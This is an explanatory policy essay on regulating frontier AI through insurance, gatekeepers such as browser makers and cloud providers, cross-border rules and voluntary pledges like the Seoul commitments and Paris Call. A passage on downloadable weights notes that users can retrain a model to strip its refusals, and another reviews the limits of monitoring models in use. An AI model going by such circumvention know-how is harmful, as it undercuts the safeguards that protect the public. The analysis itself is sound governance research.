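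Insurance also depends on someone being liable. If developers were protected from claims over customers' misuse, as Ball proposes, their insurers would lose a reason to demand safeguards against it. A legislature could adopt both this protection and compulsory insurance, but each would weaken the other.

### Do insurers reduce risk?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often regulate better than governments because they have data on past claims, money at stake and competitors to beat. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to do so. For example, if an insurer pays for safety research, its competitors may copy the results, and a client that has become safer can move to a cheaper insurer the next year. Insurers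 can also profit from a risky industry by charging higher premiums.

There is good evidence that insurance can either reduce or increase harm. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). When Michigan ended a public fund that had paid for clean-ups, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20 percent as a result. In a 2004 study of American states between 1970 and 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia concluded that wider car insurance cover increased traffic deaths, probably because insured drivers took less care.

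In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith examined the policies that cover company directors against shareholder lawsuits. Although the claims were large, insurers did little to monitor how their clients ran their companies.

Insurers seem to do best when accidents are common enough to count and inspectors know what causes them, as with fuel tanks. Neither is true of catastrophes caused by frontier AI. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each would pay a premium large enough to justify the insurer sending a team of engineers. Compulsory insurance is therefore more promising for break-ins and faulty agents than for the rare disasters that worry Congress most. It might still help with those disasters indirectly, because some of the same weaknesses could cause both kinds of harm.

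### How nuclear operators share the cost

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of liability cover for each reactor, far less than a serious accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy the available cover, committed the government to cover another $500 million, and capped the industry's liability at the total.

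Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a shared fund that operators pay into only after an accident. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at any site costs more, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

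Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as he argues they did with nuclear power. A shared fund would add pressure from competitors. If six developers each owed up to $2 billion for an accident at any one of them, each would have a reason to ask how the others tested their agents, and up to $12 billion would be available to victims.

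Nuclear insurance also has limits as a precedent. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, roughly twelve times what the American scheme could pay. A cap on liability leaves the public to bear losses above it. American reactors also need a federal licence, and the regulator can shut them down, so insurance has never been the only control on nuclear risk.

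### Insurers retreat from AI

Insurers might not sell enough cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

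Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. They can spread the cost of unrelated fires over thousands of policies, but one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. The *Financial Times* had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3 percent of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe.

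While insurance remains voluntary, a developer that can't get cover can operate without it. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate lawfully. That might keep a reckless company out of business, but it might equally stop a careful one whose risks no insurer knew how to price. Legislators could avoid this by requiring only as much cover as insurers already offer, but a requirement that low would give developers little additional reason to prevent a catastrophe. A higher requirement would probably need a shared fund or a government guarantee behind it, and the government would then have to decide what to charge each developer.

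## Companies that regulate others by controlling access

Frontier developers can operate without insurance for now, but they need chips and data centres to house them. A company that controls something others need, known as a gatekeeper, can regulate them without a statute. It sets conditions for access, watches for breaches and cuts off violators. The strongest example in technology comes from web browsers, whose makers have twice pushed a large company out of the business of vouching for websites.

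### Certificates and root stores

When someone opens a bank's website, a criminal who controls the local network could send a fake copy. The bank's server therefore presents a certificate, a digital file that ties the bank's web address to a cryptographic key that only the bank should hold. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to an authority on a built-in list known as a root store. Otherwise, it shows a full-page warning.

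Any authority in the root store can vouch for any website, so every website's security depends on the least careful authority. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

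Website owners choose and pay certificate authorities, much as companies choose and pay their auditors. Thorough checks cost an authority money, and careless ones mostly endanger the websites' visitors, who are not its customers. Browser makers have more reason to be strict, because those visitors are their own users.

### How the CA/Browser Forum writes the requirements

Authorities and browser makers agree on shared requirements in the CA/Browser Forum. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, it has "no regulatory or industry powers" over its members or anyone else. A new requirement goes through these steps:

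1. A member drafts a ballot, and two other members endorse it.
2. Members discuss the text for at least seven days.
3. They vote by public email over the next seven days.
4. The ballot passes if two-thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the browser side's votes are in favour. Abstentions do not count.
5. Members have 30 or 60 days to declare any patents that the new text would affect.

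Each face-to-face meeting also begins with someone reading out an antitrust statement that forbids discussion of prices, customers or planned products. The founders of the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI may need a similar precaution.

A dispute over how long certificates should last showed that the authorities' apparent veto under the voting rule gave them little power. In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days, and an authority could reuse its original checks for another 825, so a mistake might take four and a half years to disappear. Google proposed roughly halving this. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven browser-side members voted in favour but only 11 of the 31 authorities that cast a yes or no vote did, so the proposal failed.

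Five months later, Apple imposed the limit by itself. Its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued from September 2020 that lasted longer than 398 days, according to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020). An authority that ignored Apple would have sold certificates that did not work on iPhones. When members voted in April 2025 on cutting the limit in stages to 47 days, no authority opposed it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). GoDaddy and GlobalSign, which had voted against the 2019 proposal, voted for this one. Better software for renewing certificates may have changed their minds, but they also knew that a no vote might not stop a browser company from imposing the limit anyway.

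### What the public logs revealed about Symantec

Audits missed many bad certificates, so Google's engineers developed a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. An authority records each certificate it issues in a log that anyone can search and nobody can secretly alter. From January 2015, Google's Chrome browser required this logging for the certificates that involve the most thorough identity checks.

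That September, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, announced that the logs had revealed a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. A brand owned by Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), its staff then found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. Google told Symantec to undergo an outside audit and to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

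In January 2017 an outside researcher posted further examples of suspicious Symantec certificates to a public mailing list run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser (Ayer 2017, *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates*). Some of the certificates gave "test" as the name of both the organisation that owned them and its town in Korea. Symantec replied that an audited partner had issued them. Within days another participant, Hanno Böck, noticed that the partner's audit report did not list two of the three Symantec signing certificates involved. A Google engineer posted seven sets of questions, including why Symantec's earlier reforms had not prevented this. Because the list was public, competitors, customers and other browser makers could read and check Symantec's answers, whereas an inspector might have asked the same questions in private.

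### How browser makers removed Symantec

In March 2017 Google reported that the number of suspect certificates had grown from an initial 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. At least four outside organisations had been able to issue certificates through Symantec's systems without proper supervision.

Symantec was hard to punish because so many websites used its certificates, which made up more than 30 percent of all valid ones in January 2015. If Chrome had rejected them overnight, users would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore warnings altogether. Google also worried that if only one browser acted, people would blame that browser.

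It therefore proposed a gradual withdrawal, and the public discussion changed the details. One website developer complained that the schedule, which shortened the accepted age of certificates with each Chrome release, was too confusing to follow. The final version, in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), used fixed dates:

| Date | What happened or was due to happen |
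|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Another authority, DigiCert, takes over issuing; Chrome will not trust later certificates from Symantec's old systems |
| April 2018 | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when full logging began |
| October 2018 | Chrome starts to reject all the rest |

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* says several browser makers agreed on the withdrawal, and gives similar dates for Firefox. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* adds that Google applied the last step to a small share of Chrome users first, then to everyone over several weeks.

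In August 2017, before the sanction took full effect, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a 30 percent stake in DigiCert (Symantec, 2017). It had bought the business for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. The sanction therefore ended Symantec's role without ruining the company, and its customers could keep their websites running by replacing their certificates.

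### Entrust and the cost of a bad response

Entrust's original mistake was much smaller. In March 2024 it learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that Entrust argued the omission had no effect on security, kept issuing the faulty certificates and proposed changing the rule. The requirements gave Entrust five days to cancel the certificates, but by 1 May it had cancelled 55 percent.

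Mozilla considered the incidents relatively minor at first but thought Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. Entrust had promised improvements after similar problems in 2020. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, found Entrust's new commitments little different from those it had broken.

Google acted first, announcing on 27 June in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome's trust in Entrust was no longer justified after six years of compliance failures and unmet promises. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November, and Mozilla set its cut-off at 30 November. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. Shorter certificate lifetimes, by then capped at 398 days, had made the harshest sanction less disruptive, because the browser makers could let old certificates run out instead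 of forcing every customer to replace them at once.

Entrust (2025) announced in January that it had sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo. It completed the transfer in September.

This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Browser makers asked for explanations, demanded audits and extra logging, and removed a certificate authority only after it had failed to reform. They also based the final decision more on the company's later conduct than on its first mistake.

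### Why the sanction was believable

The logs let people with no connection to the authority see many breaches. Only a few browser makers needed to agree, because most people use one of their products. Once removed, an authority could not sell working certificates to the public, but its customers could buy them elsewhere the same day. The ease of switching is the most important difference, because a gatekeeper can threaten a severe penalty more credibly when the penalty does little harm to bystanders.

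Enforcement still burdened bystanders. One website owner complained in the Symantec discussion that Google was hurting thousands of innocent sites over procedural disputes, and doubted that a single Symantec certificate would ever harm anyone. The browser makers did not have to prove that anyone had used a Symantec certificate in an attack. Their record therefore shows that they could enforce rules, but not how many attacks the rules prevented.

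Symantec and Entrust also had no independent body to appeal to. In Symantec's case, Google was judging a matter that affected its own business, because it ran a certificate authority whose certificates then traced back to a Symantec brand. The final plan exempted a few separately managed and audited authorities, including Google's, for a good technical reason. A 2024 EU law limits browser makers' discretion by requiring them to recognise certain certificates from authorities that European governments supervise.

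### Card payments and a chain of contracts

Visa and Mastercard also control something that shops need, but they reach the shops through banks. Five card networks founded a council in 2006 to manage the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which tells businesses how to protect card data. The rules reach a shop in four steps:

1. The council writes the standard and approves assessors, but does not punish anyone.
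2. Each card network requires its member banks to make sure that the shops they serve comply.
3. The bank writes this duty into its contract with the shop. A shop with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a full annual assessment, while most small shops fill in a questionnaire.
4. After a theft, the network can charge the bank, which recovers the money from the shop.

For example, hackers stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010. Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's two banks, which passed the bill to Genesco. Genesco had no direct contract with Visa that required it to pay, but it paid and then sued Visa to get the money back.

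The networks' main difficulty is that no public log shows whether a shop protects its data, so they rely on assessors whom large shops choose and pay. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing data on 40 million cards. In its *Payment Security Report* (2020), Verizon found that only about 28 percent of the organisations it examined had stayed fully compliant between annual assessments. Verizon sells such assessments, so it had a reason to draw attention to the problem.

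The threat of exclusion is also less credible here, because a network earns money from every payment. Visa removed Heartland, a company that processed payments for shops, from its list of compliant firms in March 2009, after criminals stole data on about 130 million cards from the company. Heartland kept processing payments and was back on the list within about two months. Fines work better in this system because a network can fine a company without losing its business.

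### App stores that compete with the apps they review

Apple decides which apps iPhone users can install from its App Store, the only ordinary source of apps in most countries. Its reviewers check each app and update against published guidelines. They rejected about 1.9 million of roughly 7.8 million submissions in 2024, according to Apple's transparency report. The reviews give Apple detailed knowledge of the products. Apple can also remove apps, a sanction developers fear because it cuts them off from most of their iPhone customers.

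But Apple also sells its own apps. In 2018 it introduced a tool for limiting screen time, and over the following months it removed or restricted many competing apps that parents used. Apple said these apps relied on a technology that gave their makers too much control over children's phones. This was a serious privacy concern, but Apple had tolerated the technology for years. In 2019 it let such apps use the technology again under stricter conditions. Outsiders could not easily tell how much privacy had motivated the original decision.

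The European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion in March 2024 for stopping music apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Apple had its own music service, and it charged competitors a commission on sales through their apps. Browser makers have conflicts of interest too, but while Apple's review files are private, anyone can search the certificate logs and read the arguments before a browser maker removes a certificate authority.

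An app store could in principle discipline an AI developer. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, Elon Musk's social network and chatbot, after users made sexual images of people without their consent. Both apps stayed available. Even if the stores had removed them, people could have opened either service in a browser.

### What chip and cloud suppliers can see and refuse

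Frontier developers depend on only a few suppliers of chips and computing power, so these suppliers seem well placed to control access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, to act as regulatory intermediaries. The providers would verify customers' identities, as banks do, keep records of large computing jobs and cut off customers that broke the rules.

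| Supplier | What it can usually see | What it can refuse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, such as Nvidia | Who ordered the chips, and how many | Future orders and technical support | Chips already sold keep working |
| Cloud provider, such as Microsoft or Amazon | Who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long | Further use of the computers | It often cannot see what the customer is computing |

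A cloud provider could notice that a developer had started a huge training run, but it couldn't tell from the amount of computing used whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The size of a training run is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Ansari notes that a developer might match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations by using only 10^24 and letting the model make many attempts at each problem. The provider would then have to monitor how people use the model, which involves enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, and intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs would.

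Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that the technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But they were ready only where the company running the model cooperated and the user had limited skill. None was adequate against a capable state. The individual ratings are approximate, because a second person rated seven of the twenty and disagreed slightly on two. Still, the dependence on cooperation is a serious problem for any supplier that wants to discipline a developer.

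Cloud providers sometimes act against important customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records without looking at the customer's data. The case shows that a provider can cut off services to part of a powerful organisation, but may need journalists to find breaches of its terms.

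### Customers too valuable to cut off

Suspending a frontier developer would cost a cloud provider far more than acting against Symantec cost browser makers, which had no comparable investment in the company. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI was worth roughly $135 billion. If a suspension reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion on its shares, in addition to any lost sales.

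Similar ties connect most of the industry. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and supply it with computing power. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion and $5 billion respectively in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A shareholder has some reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy its investment, and it can press the developer's managers in private. But it also has a strong reason to avoid publicly suspending the developer's access.

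OpenAI and Anthropic also each use several suppliers, so a supplier that imposed strict conditions might lose their business to the others. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so no outside cloud provider can impose conditions on it. And because Google supplies Anthropic while competing with it, any safety condition it imposed would raise the suspicion that it was meant to hurt a rival, as Apple's treatment of screen-time apps did.

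Suppliers could reduce these problems by agreeing on the same conditions and letting an independent body decide when a developer had broken them. Without a statute, that agreement could violate antitrust law, since competing suppliers would be jointly refusing to serve a customer.

### Why downloadable weights escape

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of access to it. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro without contacting Moonshot. A licence may forbid dangerous uses, but the developer can't see a breach on someone else's computer or take back the files. A website that hosts the weights can delete them, but existing copies remain. Users can also retrain a model to remove its refusals. Ansari finds that such retraining defeats safeguards built into the model, but that controls on the platform that runs it may survive.

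The largest downloadable models still need expensive chips that most people rent, so a cloud provider could refuse to run one for a suspicious customer. This is a weaker barrier than a root store, because the customer could try another provider, buy the chips or use a smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer. The barrier will weaken further as small models improve.

### Terms of use as rules for customers

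A developer that keeps its weights private can regulate its own customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies forbid uses such as fraud and getting help with weapons. The developers scan conversations for violations and can block a request or close an account. They have a good view of what customers do, and closing an ordinary subscriber's account loses them only a tiny share of their revenue.

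Closing an account does not always stop the person. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over violent conversations but did not tell the police, because it saw no imminent threat. The user opened a second account and in February 2026 carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, but a company that can only refuse service may need to report some cases to authorities with other powers.

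Large customers are harder to regulate this way. Some negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, which makes breaches difficult to investigate. Outsiders also have no public log they can use to check whether a developer applies its rules as strictly to large customers as to individual users.

### The Pentagon punishes its supplier

The US military was a customer that could retaliate against Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

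On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. The designation restricts military contractors' use of Claude as well as the Pentagon's own. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and said the agreement contained limits similar to Anthropic's.

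The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, with opposite results:

| Court | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | Suspended one designation in March; in August found it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation in April; upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

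Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its Pentagon case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The government's concerns were reasonable. An army can't safely depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw a model during an operation, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company's executives decide how a country fights. But the Pentagon could have dealt with both concerns by buying from someone else, whereas the designation also penalised Anthropic's business with other companies.

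The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability also lets a developer enforce its terms of use. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military contracts will have a reason to supply models it can no longer control.

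## How private rules cross borders

Apple's 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes bound certificate authorities worldwide, because their customers' websites had to work on iPhones. A government with a large market can bind foreign companies in much the same way, by setting conditions for selling to its residents. Rules also cross borders when companies jointly promise to follow them everywhere, or when one country's regulator accepts tests done in another.

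### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California sets stricter limits on car exhaust than the US government does, and carmakers met them to keep selling in such a large market. Other states then adopted California's limits. German manufacturers already made cars for California, so they supported stricter rules in Europe, which competitors with fewer American sales would find harder to meet. A company that has already paid to follow a strict rule abroad gains an advantage if its rivals at home must follow it too.

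The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that one government's rule can change what companies do worldwide even if no other government adopts it. She called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and set out five conditions for it:

- **Market size.** Companies can't afford to give up the market.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- **Strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the weaker ones too.
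- **Targets that cannot move.** A rule about products sold to Europeans applies wherever the seller is based, whereas a tax on capital may drive the capital away.
- **Non-divisibility.** Running one version worldwide is cheaper than keeping a separate version for Europe.

For AI, the last condition matters most. Suppose that following a European rule in the rest of the world would cost a developer c a year, and that maintaining a separate European version would cost d. A developer that stays in Europe follows the rule everywhere when

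c < d.

An online form for objecting to the use of personal data is easy to restrict to one region. If restricting it to Europe costs $1 million, and offering it to everyone would cost $20 million in lost training data, the developer will offer it only to Europeans. But if a rule requires the developer to remove dangerous material from its training data, a separate European model needs its own training run. If that costs $500 million, the developer will probably remove the material for everyone. The developer can also launch late in Europe, or not at all, if complying would cost more than its European customers bring in.

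### What developers changed for Europe

Italy's data-protection authority prompted OpenAI to make changes worldwide, in Europe and in Italy alone in 2023. At the end of March, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI then gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training, gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data, and asked users in Italy to confirm their age. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the worldwide setting, because business customers had also been worried about confidentiality.

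Companies limited other changes to Europe. In August 2024 X promised an Irish court that it would not train Grok on about three months of European users' posts, but made no such promise about posts by users elsewhere. Meta's licence for its Llama models that process images did not cover companies based in the EU, because Meta considered European regulation too unpredictable.

Safety work on the model itself should spread more easily. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the AI Act would influence companies and legislators outside Europe. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its worldwide framework two months after the EU's code of practice required signatories to assess it. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the code influenced this decision, and OpenAI signed the same code without adding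 the risk to its own framework. A developer can also make different promises to each regulator, even if it has only one model. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate document to comply with California's law.

Developers can just as easily limit reporting to the jurisdiction that requires it. Other governments may never see the safety reports that a European regulator receives, but anyone can read the training data summaries that the AI Act requires developers to publish.

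Bradford describes a second form of the effect, in which other governments copy the EU's law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the AI Act does on high-risk ones. But the EU has since postponed its own high-risk rules, which gives other countries less reason to hurry.

The United States could use its market in the same way. The release test that Demis Hassabis proposed would cover foreign models too. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The threat of exclusion would work on a developer that needs American customers, but it would have little effect on one that publishes downloadable weights, since Americans could still run copies.

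### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's testing. A 1998 agreement, for example, lets American laboratories certify telecoms equipment for sale in the EU, and European laboratories certify it for sale in the United States. The manufacturer pays for one round of tests instead of two. Mutual recognition requires a clearly defined test, and each side must trust the other's laboratories.

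Frontier AI has few settled tests and little trust. Government testing institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but no government has to accept another's results. The White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers suggests that even close allies may not want to share the work of testing.

Developers have their own reasons to want recognition. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or agreed to federal testing. SB 53, signed the next month, lets the state accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, but does not let it accept the EU code. Recognition would have saved developers some duplicated work, but it would also have let them choose the least strict scheme unless California had first checked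 that the schemes were equally strict.

In his September essay, Dario Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival powers by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considered a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thought shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

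### The Seoul commitments

Companies can promise to follow a rule in every country without waiting for governments to agree. Sixteen did so in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, South Korea's Naver, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and China's Zhipu.

Each company promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. They also promised to say how outsiders, such as governments and independent evaluators, took part in assessing risks.

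METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. They make up 60 percent of the signatories, and none is Chinese. About half of the twelve published in the two weeks before the Paris summit, so the deadline evidently helped. xAI had released only a draft by the summit, then missed its own deadline for the final version and published it in August.

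These figures are counts of documents, and a company could publish a weak one without breaking its promise. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and appointed nobody to judge them. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, no organization had the authority to decide whether the company was still keeping its Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not control.

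Governments were supposed to fill the gaps the companies had left. According to TVC News, they had agreed with AI companies that the Paris summit would define the levels of risk that would require international action. The summit did not do this, and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity". France had widened the agenda to innovation and investment, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participants had to present the companies' safety policies in hotels around the city. The summit was meant to hold companies to their deadline, but those that missed it therefore faced little embarrassment there.

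### The Chinese industry's commitments

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with a research institute under China's industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and computing infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks.

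In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found considerable overlap between the Chinese companies' promises and the Seoul text. But the Chinese companies did not promise to publish risk thresholds or to hold back a model that crossed one. These omissions matter more for developers that release downloadable weights, because they can't recall the weights after release.

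The alliance's commitments carry no penalties, but the Chinese state has many ways to penalize companies. Developers must already test public chatbots, mainly for forbidden content, and then register them with the internet regulator. A Chinese company may therefore take voluntary commitments from a ministry-linked body more seriously than an American company takes those from a summit. This would be because of the Chinese company's relationship with its own government, which foreign customers and regulators cannot see or rely on.

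### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 combines promises by governments and companies in one text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society or research organisations as signatories. Global News also counted Japan as a supporter, but the official list does not include it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

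The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public collection. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the other duties. Developers will disclose known risks, make it easier for qualified outsiders to evaluate their models, create ways to shut a model down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Both will improve early warnings about serious incidents.

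The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call promises outside testing only "where appropriate". Developers also commit to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. This commitment has some force in the EU, but it adds little in the US, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, because the US government had set no binding standards for frontier models. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word.

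The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology-law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting as evidence that voluntary standards do not work.

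### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 and presented ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had helped draft them in confidential talks. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that ran the talks, said they were not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system".

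Most of the principles are very general, for example that AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design". A few passages are more specific. Decisions to kill or convict someone must remain genuinely human, and absolute limits on biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself will need an international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). The companies endorsed limits but left it to governments to make them binding.

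Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company formally signed the principles, which include no enforcement or reporting. Royal sources treated the companies' help with the drafting and attendance at the reception as signs of support. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis welcoming the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. Stuart Russell, who heads an international association for safe AI, also welcomed it, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on deciding alone.

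| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 20 companies | 17 Chinese companies at first | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 other organisations at first | None formally; companies helped draft them |
| **Main duties** | Publish thresholds and safeguards; hold back a model that can't meet them | Create safety teams, test models, protect data | Share evaluation results, warn of incidents, be able to shut models down | Respect ten general principles |
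| **Who checks** | Nobody with formal authority | No independent body | No new body; outside evaluators and national authorities have a role | Nobody |
| **Deadline** | February 2025 for the policy | None | None | None |
| **Sanction** | None | None in the text | None | None |

The Seoul commitments are the oldest of the four and still the easiest to check, because anyone could see in February 2025 whether a company had published its policy. The Paris Call covers more of what happens after a failure. Its signatories could make it much easier to check by setting a date for the first shared results.

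A developer can also choose which pledge to join, and can look cooperative by supporting the least demanding one. Google signed in Seoul and helped with the Dumfries House Principles, but had not signed the Paris Call, which is more demanding than the principles. It may have had good reasons, and the Call remains open.

### A rival centre in Shanghai

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The Chinese government said the organisation would help countries share technology, bring AI to poorer ones, and align their rules and technical standards. Li warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposed organisation's members would be governments, so it resembles a UN agency more than the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

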